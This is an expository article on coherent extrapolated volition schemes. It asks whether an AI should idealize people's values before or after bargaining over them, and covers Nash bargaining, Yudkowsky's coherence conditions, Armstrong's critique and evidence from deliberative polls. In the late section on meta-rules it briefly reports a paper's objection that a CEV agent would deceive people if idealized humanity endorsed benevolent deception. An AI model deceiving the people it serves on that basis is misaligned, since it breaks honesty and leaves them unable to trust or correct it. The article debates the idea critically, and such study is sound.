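# Whether to idealize values before or after bargaining in extrapolated volition schemes

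## Idealizing, bargaining and the orders in which they can be combined

Extrapolated volition schemes propose that a very powerful AI should act on people's behalf according to what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had thought for longer, which may differ a good deal from what they ask for today. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. People disagree, and may go on disagreeing however long they think, so such a scheme also needs a way to settle conflicts. A hypothetical bargain is one natural candidate. If the designers use one, they have to decide whether to idealize people's values before or after the bargaining.

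### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the person he asks knows that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he decides on box A. A helper could tell Fred about the mistake, open the boxes for him, quietly move the diamond, or just give him box B. Calling any of these help relies on a judgment about what Fred would choose if he knew what the helper knows.

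Making that judgment is idealization, also called extrapolation, and the hypothetical Fred who knows the diamond's location is Fred's idealized self. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, adds that besides knowing more facts, an idealized self may have considered more arguments and may understand itself better. Someone who wants revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone campaigning to outlaw green shoes might stop after seeing how much of their motive was bitterness toward the people who wear them.

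The reason to build an AI around extrapolated volition, rather than have it simply do as it is told, is that a powerful AI would carry out mistaken instructions thoroughly and perhaps irreversibly. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. People today can't rule out being wrong in a similar way, and fixing the AI's goal to their present opinions would make any such error permanent.

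The diamond case is easy because the Fred who knows about box B is almost exactly the actual Fred. Yudkowsky then poses a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is asked what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by the end he might have rejected most of what his people believe. Yudkowsky calls the gap between the present Fred and the educated one "distance". It is short if the present person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. The intuitive appeal of idealization comes mostly from short-distance cases, but most questions a superintelligence would have to settle involve longer distances.

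### Why idealized people may still need to bargain

Suppose two people ask for juice and the helper can bring only one kind. Better information would lead both to reject a poisoned carton, but it wouldn't settle whether they get orange or apple. Arbital suggests looking for a juice that both would like, and failing that, finding one that the first person likes and the second doesn't much mind, or flipping a coin. The same entry grants that two people might expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree about moral matters too. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) likewise warns against imagining that an aligned AI would require, or bring about, agreement on everything, and ties any practical analysis to the physical resources available to the AI. That seems right, since a helper who could bring both juices wouldn't have to choose between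 the two people's tastes.

Some disagreements over values persist even when resources are abundant. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to eliminate the ones full of suffering. The winner controls the first artificial general intelligence and can impose its values everywhere. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each can expect 50 from the race. They could instead agree that the welfarists will remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and keep some copies of everything for diversity. If both sides rate that outcome at about 60, both do better with the deal than with the race, without changing their views about nature.

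Instead of bargaining, one could add up everyone's preferences and have the AI maximize the total. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that bargaining and social contract approaches are more politically tractable than aggregation when values are diverse and contested. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) argues that easy bargaining matters in practice because nations that cannot agree on how to share one system may each build their own, in an arms race that leaves less time to make them safe.

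### The disagreement point and the Nash solution

A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes the parties could bring about together and a disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if no agreement is reached. In the race above the disagreement point is 50 for each side. The standard rule for choosing among the possible agreements comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imposed three conditions on a solution. There must be no alternative that both parties prefer. Parties in symmetrical positions must do equally well. And deleting options that the parties would not have chosen anyway must leave the result alone. These conditions, he proved, single out the outcome $x$ that maximizes the product of the gains,

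$$(u_1(x) - d_1)\,(u_2(x) - d_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the parties' utilities, numbers that represent how strongly each prefers one outcome to another, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their utilities at the disagreement point. This outcome is the Nash bargaining solution.

Suppose two people are dividing 10 units of something that both value in proportion to the amount. If each gets nothing without a deal, an even split gives the largest product of their gains, 5 × 5 = 25. If the first person would keep 4 units even without a deal, the product becomes $(x-4)(10-x)$, where $x$ is the first person's share. This peaks at $x = 7$, so the split moves to 7 and 3. The first person gets more because they have less to lose from walking away, even though neither person's tastes have changed.

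Nash assumed that his bargainers were highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed of each other's tastes. His theory therefore already idealizes the negotiation, but it takes the parties' wants as given. If two perfectly rational people are both wrong about where the diamond is, they will divide the boxes efficiently, but at least one of them will still be disappointed.

A hypothetical bargain has no obvious disagreement point. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) faces this problem because it models the moral theories that an uncertain person finds plausible as parties to a negotiation. Theories don't really negotiate, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and someone has to choose a disagreement point. The candidates listed in the paper include the worst available result for each party,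 "doing nothing", and a lottery in which one party, drawn at random, gets its favourite option. Much the same problem arises for idealized selves, since they never actually meet.

The choice can be disastrous. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with identifying a problem for the lottery. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would gain by handing over the entire future in exchange for a promise of no hell.

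### Four procedures

Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the utilities of the people now alive. Let $E$ be the idealization map, which takes a person's present values to those of their idealized self. Let $B$ be a bargaining rule, such as Nash's, which takes several people's values and a disagreement point and returns an agreement. The agreement may be an outcome or a merged goal for the AI to pursue.

On the idealize-first order, each person's values go through $E$ separately and the idealized selves then strike the deal:

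$$B(E(u_1), \dots, E(u_n)).$$

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes a similar approach. It includes a prompt telling a language model to simulate the conclusion that bargainers would reach under idealized circumstances. The model lists everyone with a stake in the situation and the possible actions, then runs the negotiation as if all the stakeholders were present and were rational actors seeking mutual benefit. The similarity is only partial because the prompt idealizes the conditions of the negotiation more than the bargainers themselves.

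The reverse order has present people merge their goals first and applies idealization to the result:

$$E(B(u_1, \dots, u_n)).$$

Stuart Armstrong proposed something close to this in a short post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*. He observed that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may behave almost identically from day to day. They differ more in how they vote or give to charity, and most of all in how they would redesign the universe. If extrapolation draws mainly on their ideals for the universe, then "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes." Armstrong, who already disliked CEV, thought it would be much better to construct humanity's combined volition first and extrapolate it afterwards.

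Present people can also bargain first without merging their goals, by signing a contingent agreement, whose terms depend on what they learn later. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of Adam and Annie, who are both unsure about moral realism, roughly the view that there are facts about what is good. Adam agrees to pay Annie if AI systems conclude after extensive reflection that realism is true, and Annie agrees to pay Adam if they conclude that it is false. Both can expect to gain because Annie cares more about having resources if realism is true. Suppose they think the odds are even, that a unit of resources is worth 1 to Adam either way, and that it is worth 3 to Annie if realism is true and 1 if it is false. Adam promises 4 units and Annie promises 6. Adam's expected gain is ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1, and Annie's is ½ × 12 − ½ × 6 =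 3.

Both of them gain ex ante, that is, judged before the uncertainty resolves. Ex post, judged afterwards, one of them has paid and got nothing back, and would not have signed knowing the answer. Forethought compares this with insuring a house against lightning, which nobody will do for you once the lightning has struck. More formally, the parties choose a rule $c$ that assigns an outcome $c(s)$ to each possible finding $s$, and person $i$ values the rule at

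$$\sum_s p(s)\, u_i(c(s), s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of the finding. The findings can concern the parties themselves. A contract might give Annie the forest unless Adam's idealized self turns out to care about it.

The remaining procedure interleaves reflection and negotiation. An AI could extrapolate people together, letting them argue, influence each other and make offers as they develop. Yudkowsky's description of CEV includes the condition that people "had grown up farther together", and he explains that the model should not show the person you would become alone in a padded cell, because real people influence one another and some of that influence makes them nicer. In symbols, each person's values at one stage depend on everybody's values at the stage before, $u_i^{t+1} = F_i(u_1^t, \dots, u_n^t)$, and the bargain can happen at any stage or be spread over all of them. The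 result then depends heavily on which influences $F_i$ includes. Presumably it should include good arguments but not threats. Yudkowsky allows that some ways in which ideas spread may not be worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

People can also bargain over the procedure itself. In an example from Arbital, two physicists, Millikan and Nannikan, disagree by a factor of a million about the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI built with the other's figure or with one halfway between. They could still agree to give the AI sound rules of inference and let it find the answer, especially before it has produced one. People with different values might similarly agree on an extrapolation procedure. So even a strictly idealize-first scheme may rest on a deal between people whose values have not been idealized, and those people may prefer one order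 to the other because they expect to do better under it.

### How can a compromise reflect?

The formula $E(B(u_1, \dots, u_n))$ hides a difficulty that idealize-first schemes do not have. Idealization makes sense for minds. Fred has beliefs that can be corrected, and reasons for wanting the box that survive the correction. A compromise has no beliefs or reasons of its own. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists have settled on removing 60% of the suffering wild animals, and then it turns out that insects feel nothing. A welfarist can respond by losing interest in insects, and an ecologist can respond by asking for the insects back. But the 60% figure reflects how strongly the two groups pushed against each other, and there is no further purpose behind it for the new fact to bear on.

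One repair is to idealize each component and keep the weights that the present parties agreed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version of Nash's rule which would serve here:

$$(E(u_1)(x) - d_1)^{w_1} \cdots (E(u_n)(x) - d_n)^{w_n}.$$

The idealized selves now have to value the disagreement point, and the exponents $w_i$ represent each party's share of influence. If two people divide 10 units with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree, they end up with 7 and 3. The split was the same earlier, when the first person had 4 units to fall back on, so weights are one way to preserve a present advantage after the circumstances that produced it have gone.

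The weights are exponents because utilities have no natural unit. Doubling every number in $E(u_1)$ leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but in a weighted sum it would double the first person's weight. The parties would then also have to agree in advance on how to scale values that nobody has yet worked out. In the weighted product, the doubling makes no difference. But the repair keeps very little of the original order, because the result is idealize-first bargaining with weights fixed by people who had not yet reflected.

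The other repair is to extrapolate the group's discussion. The AI works out what the parties would conclude if they kept discussing their compromise with better information and more time. A commenter on Armstrong's post tried to make this precise by defining a group's "extrapolated ideal mind" as what the group would think and wish if it understood what the AI understands and reasoned as well, but only "where these thoughts and wishes agree rather than disagree." This brings back the original problem, because the definition doesn't cover cases where the members still disagree. Extrapolating the discussion also comes very close to extrapolating people together, and how close depends on whether the members may reopen the deal. If they may, the present bargain is only the starting point for a new negotiation. Otherwise, reflection can only fill in what the bargain left vague, and the ecologists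 and welfarists must keep to 60% whatever they learn about insects.

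## How coherent extrapolated volition orders the two steps

In its original form, coherent extrapolated volition idealizes people first and then tests for agreement, with no bargaining step. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act on the wishes that people's idealized selves would share. His definition first lists four changes to people: they know more, think faster, are more the people they wished they were, and have "grown up farther together." It then keeps only the results on which the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere. The fourth change complicates this order, since people can hardly grow up together without influencing one another and making deals.

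Yudkowsky fixes one part of the order himself. The procedure must determine which of Fred's desires he would want it to count before it determines his extrapolated volition. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve. He says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but examining his mind would show that this is a rationalization and that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition before anyone weighs Fred's wishes against Steve's. If Fred instead bargained as he is now, Steve might have to offer him something to drop the plan.

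### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three provisional measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. One is distance, the gap between the present person and the idealized one. Fred's change of heart about Steve is at medium distance because he would need a long course of education and argument before the answer seemed obvious.

Spread is unpredictability. For example, there may be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, because of quantum randomness, unknown facts or a calculation too large to carry out. Idealization can increase spread, because someone unsure what kind of person to become may also be unsure about many later decisions. It can also reduce spread, since a person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

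*SIAI CV critique* argues that spread is likely to defeat the whole scheme, because a prediction is a probability distribution over possible futures and there may be no single collective volition that holds across all of them. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that groups can be easier to predict than individuals. An AI that couldn't predict any particular person's conclusion might still be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposition. This helps only where extrapolated humanity reaches the same conclusion in most of the possible futures. Yudkowsky wrote in a later comment that in other cases the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself."

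Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone is muddled about bananas if they would turn one down when offered it and complain if they didn't get one. Arbital has a similar example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see which the person picks, explain the circularity and ask what they would like done about it, or leave the topping to them and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

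### When wishes cohere

Yudkowsky defines coherence as "strong agreement between many extrapolated individual volitions". Those volitions must not be muddled or spread out on the matter, and strong disagreement must not counter them. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less.

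This is why a minority can block a majority. In Yudkowsky's example, 60% of humanity lean one way, but weakly and with some muddle, and the 10% who clearly and strongly want the opposite might cancel them out. If we simply multiplied numbers by strength, each member of the minority would have to care six times as much to balance the majority. But he gives no formula, and he wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create, so weaker opposition might be enough.

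Yudkowsky also asks for less agreement when the AI is to prevent something than when it is to bring something about, because saying "yes" to one of a hundred possible futures means saying "no" to the other ninety-nine. Distance and spread should also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% probability that people's very distant idealized selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

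Unlike the coherence test, a bargain can produce a split that neither person wants. If two people each want all 10 units of something, even after idealization, the Nash solution gives them 5 each, provided neither gets anything without a deal. The coherence test finds that neither wants the units destroyed, but it may find no other agreement. If both would come to want an even split, the AI could act on that, but otherwise the test won't produce one. Readers often asked Yudkowsky how the procedure forces people's volitions to cohere, and he answered that it doesn't. Humanity may turn out to want nothing in the relevant sense, in which case the AI should stop safely instead of making up an answer.

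### Separately or together

Yudkowsky defines coherence by comparing individual volitions that the AI has already extrapolated. He also describes extrapolation as starting with individuals. The AI approximates what would happen if someone gave you new knowledge, had you think for a year, and looked at your opinions after you had grown up for fifty years. On this evidence, CEV is idealize-first.

*CEV-inspired models*, a forum post that tries to make the idea concrete, has the same structure. Its model predicts what each person would choose in hypothetical situations and resolves contradictions between those choices using the person's own views about how to do so. It then rescales everyone's utilities, so that the best the AI could do for a person counts as 1 and the worst as 0, and adds them up. A commenter noticed that the rescaling can produce an odd result. Suppose Alice and Bob both like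 cookies, but Bob also hates being whipped. If a cookie is worth 1 to each of them and a whipping is worth −9 to Bob, then after rescaling a cookie adds 1 to Alice's utility but only 0.1 to Bob's. Alice gets the cookie because Bob's scale includes whippings that nobody intends to carry out. The post's author replied that one could discard outcomes that everyone would agree to improve on before rescaling. Either way, idealizing each person's values doesn't determine how to combine them.

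The passages about interaction are harder to fit into this picture. Yudkowsky says that a procedure for CEV "must take a shot at extrapolating human interactions". In answer to a question about accuracy, he adds that the AI is trying to extrapolate the volition of a population. He imagines it doing this with a detailed model of individual minds and their social interaction, although a rougher statistical estimate might do.

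One could try to keep the steps apart by treating other people as part of each person's environment. The AI would let Alice grow up in company, record what she ends up wanting, do the same for Bob, and compare the results. But Alice's companions have to grow up too, and Bob is one of them. If everyone develops in the same simulated history, each idealized self depends on everybody's starting values, and the procedure looks like

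$$C(E_1(u_1, \dots, u_n), \dots, E_n(u_1, \dots, u_n)),$$

where $E_i$ gives the values that person $i$ ends up with and $C$ is the test for coherence. The comparison still comes last. But a good deal of negotiation may already have happened inside the $E_i$. Suppose that an ecologist and an animal welfarist spend thirty simulated years in a political coalition and come to believe in the compromise that holds it together. The test will then record agreement, and some of that agreement began as a deal.

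Extrapolating even one person's values may require some merging. Values depend on experience, so different plausible histories could give Alice different idealized selves, with no fact about which one is really hers. In a later comment, Yudkowsky applies the word "coherent" to a single person too, saying that an AI extrapolating one human should act only on the coherent parts of that person's extrapolated volition.

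The most natural reading, then, is that people idealize together and the test for agreement comes afterwards. Nothing in the 2004 proposal has present people settle their differences first, the order Armstrong preferred. If the first attempt finds no coherence, Yudkowsky would allow a fallback of extrapolating further, then trying a different "order of evaluation", then giving up. This is only weak evidence that he had bargain-first in mind, because he mentions two possible orders without saying what they are. Elsewhere he uses the phrase for other problems, such as whether the AI should decide which desires to count before consulting them, and how it can predict a future that its own output will shape.

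Later summaries mostly don't address the order of the two steps. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, describes a system for discovering the goals "we would, upon reflection, want" AI systems to have, instead of programming in a particular moral theory. That "we" could refer to people reflecting separately or as a group. Tarleton also lists underspecified parts of the proposal. *Position* (2026) describes CEV as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united, which sounds closer to joint extrapolation. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, emphasizes the combining step. He argues that CEV has the structure of social choice, the derivation of group decisions from individual views, and that writers on CEV had barely discussed this, apart from a brief treatment by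 Tarleton.

### The one-way hatch

Since idealized people may still disagree, an AI could avoid combining their wishes by giving each person a share of the world and following that person's extrapolated volition within it. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a good final arrangement but a bad initial dynamic, his term for the first procedure the programmers write, which may later rewrite itself. The programmers would have to decide what counts as an individual, where one person's share ends and how people in different shares may affect one another. Separate volitions would provide no way to revise those decisions, so any mistake would be permanent. A collective procedure could still lead to individual shares later. For this reason, he calls the individual arrangement "a one-way hatch" and says he would start with individuals if the hatch opened the other way.

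His main example is infants. A six-month-old's mind, extrapolated strictly on its own terms, might not develop toward human adulthood, because the expectation that babies will grow up comes from their genes and parents. A wiser civilization might choose to let such minds go their own way, but an AI that began with individual volitions would have made that choice before anyone had reflected on it.

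The argument is about who can change the rules. People could be idealized separately and still vote or bargain over the rules afterwards, so it doesn't count against separate idealization. But it does count against bargain-first schemes in which present people strike a deal that their idealized selves can't reopen, because that would also be a one-way step.

The asymmetry also seems weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. People with separate shares could agree to pool them, although anyone who refused could keep their own share out. And a collective procedure leads to individual freedom only if the collective grants it. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 80% of extrapolated humanity is selfish and votes to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he calls it a real possibility. The 20% would then have no way to reverse the decision. Starting with the collective still has the advantage that it can correct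 the programmers' mistakes without everyone's consent, but the same power makes it dangerous to a minority. Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to build a procedure that permits coercion, but he would start with the collective because he isn't sure that it is correct.

### Compromise over rules and over meta-rules

Yudkowsky almost immediately had doubts about the coherence conditions, and he kept those doubts in the essay. He had conflated describing a pleasant world to live in, where an AI acts on people's shared wishes, with describing an initial dynamic, whose job is to find out what people would want to replace it. Requiring broad agreement makes sense for the first purpose but may obstruct the second.

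Suppose that the initial dynamic changes nothing without the support of 80% of idealized people, and that changing this threshold also takes 80%. If 70% of them would prefer simple majority rule, they can't get it. If the programmers had started with majority rule, the same people could have kept it or adopted the 80% threshold. Yudkowsky concludes that he would want compromise over rules but not over meta-rules, the rules for making rules. Compromise is itself a meta-rule, and it is "almost impossible to get rid of" if removing it also requires compromise. A sufficiently strong win should therefore be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The first version could include the coherence conditions only if they didn't interfere with such a rewrite.

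This is more convincing about voting thresholds than about bargaining. The 70% could offer the minority something in return for majority rule, such as a guaranteed share of resources, and the minority might accept. That bargain would remove most of the original compromise. But the minority should accept only if the guarantee would survive later votes, so some of the inertia that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid would remain.

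The proposal also removes the protection for strong minorities where they might need it most. Under the coherence conditions, an idealized 10% who care intensely could block an ordinary policy, but they might be unable to block a new constitution that takes away their power to block anything. Yudkowsky guesses that the successor to the initial dynamic would include a bill of rights. He refuses to write one in advance because he would expect to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. *Position* objects to leaving so much to extrapolated wishes. A CEV agent would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorsed some benevolent deception, whereas the paper would make honesty a constraint that no volition can override.

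Baum argues that designers can't put off the choice, because they have to decide whose views count, how to identify those views and how to combine them before the process can consider any of these questions. Similarly, men voted to give women the vote in the United States and elsewhere, because men already had it. Yudkowsky grants part of Baum's argument. An initial dynamic has to be well defined before it can answer anything, and different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each of which is best by its own standard. This doesn't worry him much so long as the result is a nice place to live. A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* imagined asking each version of CEV how the next should combine people's preferences, and suggested that the series might settle down, oscillate or diverge wildly. If where it settles depends on where it starts, letting the system revise its own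 order of operations doesn't make the first choice of order harmless.

### Paperclips, pizza and a parliament

Arbital's later account is more definite about what the AI should do when volitions fail to cohere. If they fail to cohere only in some areas, the AI should leave those areas alone. For example, nearly everyone, however idealized, might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about the best pizza topping. The AI should then protect people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of topping. If an algorithm found no coherent wish even to avoid becoming paperclips, the designers should suspect that they had defined volition badly. But they shouldn't try a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably be the one whose flaws they had failed to notice.

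Leaving things alone works less well when people disagree about a world they share than when each person can choose separately, as with pizza toppings. If idealized ecologists want wild ecosystems preserved and idealized welfarists want them greatly changed, an AI that stays out gives the ecologists most of what they want. In effect, inaction serves as the disagreement point, and it favors whoever is content with what would happen anyway. The welfarists could try to present their demand as a "no" to suffering, but it would need broad agreement under the 2004 rules because it would rule out a large set of futures, namely all those with ordinary wild predators.

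Arbital uses the parliamentary model to introduce a bargain that could benefit both sides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this model for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets a limited amount of influence, and a large part of it can go to the decisions most important under that theory. In the version for CEV, idealized people replace the theories. For example, 100 people might each have 10 units of influence. Ninety-five mildly prefer a policy that harms animals and use 0.2 units each to support it, for a total of 19. Five vegans use all 50 of their units to oppose it, and the policy fails. Arbital itself concludes that animal-rights activists needn't seize control of the AI to protect animals, since most people would gain little from hurting them.

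Under the coherence conditions, the vegans could object strongly to harming animals without losing influence over other issues, but in the parliament they have no influence left for anything else. Arbital acknowledges that some people may think it unjust that they have to use their votes to protect animals, but argues that the programmers have no particular reason to side with them over everyone who disagrees.

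The parliament meets after idealization, so this version of CEV idealizes first, but it now includes bargaining and therefore needs a disagreement point. The random lottery in Bostrom's original proposal lets a few people who want a hell for everyone else extort the rest. A safer disagreement point would still not protect a minority whose opponents care enough. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of idealized people want to own artificial people as slaves. If they would enjoy it enough, they can get their way even when the 10% who are appalled use all their influence to stop them.

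## Whether reflection brings people's values together

The further apart people's values remain after reflection, the more an extrapolation scheme needs a parliament or some other way of settling disputes. Stuart Armstrong thought reflection would drive people's values further apart, so he wanted to combine humanity's values before extrapolating them.

### Near and far ideals

Armstrong's argument in his September 2014 post *CEV* uses a distinction from construal level theory, a psychological theory of how people think about things at different distances. LessWrong's *Near far thinking* describes near-mode thinking as concrete, detailed and concerned with the here and now, and far-mode thinking as abstract and concerned with remote or hypothetical events. Armstrong's Marxist and libertarian behave alike in near mode but differ in far mode, most of all in their plans for the whole universe,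 because nobody has had to try those plans out or live with other people under them.

Armstrong thought that the world one of these people imagines as paradise "will be literal hell for the others" almost always, and quite possibly for the person imagining it. CEV is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and he expected far-mode ideals to dominate the result. The further condition that they had grown up together is meant to reconcile those ideals, but he thought it only obscured how hard that would be.

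One commenter doubted that the everyday overlap Armstrong wanted to preserve is an overlap in values. Social pressure makes people behave alike almost immediately, but their values converge much more slowly, if at all. Two people may both wait their turn in a queue, one out of respect for the others and one to avoid a scene. If they had complete power, only the first would keep waiting, but a combined volition based on their behavior would count them as agreeing.

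Even sincere everyday agreement may be too general to guide an AI. Most people think that promises matter, but an AI can't work out from that whether to preserve wild ecosystems or rebuild them. To decide, it would have to consult the ideals that Armstrong wanted to keep out of the first step, and the disagreement would return in the second step.

### Imagining a paradise and living in one

A commenter who wrote about CEV as their own design denied that extrapolation has to rely on far-mode ideals. Suppose the AI wants to know what a Christian fundamentalist would choose if they knew that God doesn't exist. It could model their reaction to being told so, but it would probably just predict that they would scream at the AI. It could instead model them as expecting the same consequences from each action as the AI does, and see which action they pick. The commenter preferred this second method,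 which they said would "mostly eliminate far mode", except where people's ideals would affect concrete situations that they live through.

Armstrong's aside supports the reply. If the Marxist would hate living in the Marxist paradise, a realistic picture of an ordinary week there should change what they want, perhaps toward something other people could accept. But the method isn't neutral between kinds of values. A deep ecologist may want some wilderness that nobody ever visits. If the AI looks only at the lives people would lead, it may give that wish very little weight.

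People also don't always stand by the choices they make in the moment. Commenters discussed heroin addicts, whose urges conflict with what they say they want. One participant suggested identifying such desires perhaps by whether the person's past self would have wanted them removed, or whether the person would be glad afterwards to have lost them. The commenter who had proposed the lived-in scenarios conceded that they hadn't explicitly formulated the issue when they devised CEV and were still unsure how to weigh urges against verbal decisions. Different weightings could produce quite different amounts of convergence, so the designers' choice of weighting would partly determine the answer to Armstrong's question.

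### Agreeing to cooperate

Another commenter accepted that people's ideals may differ widely but didn't think this was a problem for CEV, because people could compromise on a joint utility function (a single set of goals for the AI) instead of trying to conquer those they disagree with. The commenter argued that cooperation has increased over history and that, if it keeps increasing, agreement will be easier after extrapolation than before.

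One objection is that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends. That is true, but if greater knowledge tends to make people cooperate, a good prediction of what they would want if they knew more should reflect that. A more serious difficulty is that people can be willing to compromise without agreeing on what is good. Two idealized people who both understand the harm conflict does still have to decide who gets what, and the answer depends on the disagreement point (what each gets if they fail to agree). The argument that knowledge promotes cooperation therefore supports idealizing first, but only in a scheme that includes bargaining.

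People may also be tempted to expect everyone to converge on their own views. One commenter parodied this by blaming other people's disagreement on abusive childhoods, necessary math they haven't internalized, or neuroses they haven't overcome, and concluding that they will get over it in CEV. A Marxist and a libertarian can both reason this way, but they can't both be right about where everyone will end up.

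### A weekend of deliberation

Nobody can run the full extrapolation, but researchers have measured what happens when people learn about an issue and discuss it. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, analyzed nine Deliberative Polls covering thirteen issues in Texas, New Haven, Australia and Britain. In a Deliberative Poll, organizers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in randomly assigned small groups, question panels of experts and policy makers, then answer the original questions again. Moderators don't steer them toward or away from consensus.

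To measure agreement, List and colleagues took the share of participants $p_j$ who ranked each option $j$ first, and added up the squares:

$$A = p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_k^2.$$

$A$ is 1 if everyone has the same favorite and $1/k$ if people divide evenly among $k$ options. After deliberation, $A$ rose on only four of the thirteen issues, and on average it fell by 0.046.

Participants did come closer together in another respect. Suppose they all see coal, natural gas and wind power as running from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. Each person has a favorite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Someone might rank the options wind, gas, coal, but nobody would rank them wind, coal, gas. Preferences that fit a common ordering in this way are single-peaked. In a real group only some people's preferences will fit, so List and colleagues calculated

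$$S = m/n,$$

where $n$ is the size of the group and $m$ is the largest number of members whose rankings all fit the same ordering. $S$ rose by 0.101 on average. The whole increase came from the ten issues that had received less public attention beforehand, where the average rise was 0.134. On the three most prominent issues, $S$ hardly changed.

| Issue | Fit with a common ordering ($S$), before and after | Agreement on a favorite ($A$), before and after |
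|---|---|---|
| Electricity policy (WTU, a Texas utility) | 0.374 → 0.496 | 0.543 → 0.276 |
| Sharing property-tax revenue (New Haven) | 0.515 → 0.803 | 0.318 → 0.308 |
| Head of state (Australia) | 0.828 → 0.776 | 0.385 → 0.475 |

Opinion in the WTU poll became more divided. At first, about 72% of those with a clear favorite put energy conservation ahead of building coal, gas, or wind and solar plants. By the end of the weekend only 35% did, and 31% preferred new coal plants. Australians moved closer to agreement. Support for a republic with a president appointed by parliament rose from 21% to 64%, with most of the gain coming from supporters of a directly elected president.

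The changes in $S$ probably came from the deliberation itself. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the local airport first and the other half started with sharing tax revenue. In each half, $S$ on revenue sharing rose largely or entirely while that half was discussing it. Learning seems to have mattered too. On the issues with usable knowledge tests, $S$ rose by an average of 0.147 among participants who ended the weekend better informed and by 0.052 among the rest. People who were only copying the opinions of politicians they liked would have had less need to learn.

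This kind of structure makes compromise easier, even when people's favorites become more varied. If three options fit a common ordering, nobody ranks the middle one last. More generally, when everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the median person's favorite can't lose a majority vote against any alternative, and majority preferences can't form a cycle in which coal beats gas, gas beats wind and wind beats coal. Idealized ecologists and animal welfarists might still want very different things, but if they came to see their dispute as a trade-off between wildness and suffering, they could look for a point between their favorites.

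### Like-minded groups and AI mediators

People's conclusions can depend on whom they reflect with. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) report putting 63 Colorado citizens into like-minded groups to talk about same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and global warming. In Boulder, a mostly liberal city, the groups became more liberal on all three issues, and in Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, they became more conservative, so the discussions moved the two sides further apart.

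The Deliberative Polls differed from this experiment in more than group composition, since they also gave participants briefing materials and access to opposing experts. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of a suggestion in the replies to Armstrong that the AI should extrapolate each community separately. That would put people in roughly the position of the Colorado groups, but for much longer. If the ecologists grow up only with other ecologists, the AI may find a divergence that its own procedure helped create.

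A mediator can also influence whether people converge. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants. Participants first write their opinions on a political or social question. One language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. The participants then criticize the leading statement, and the system revises it.

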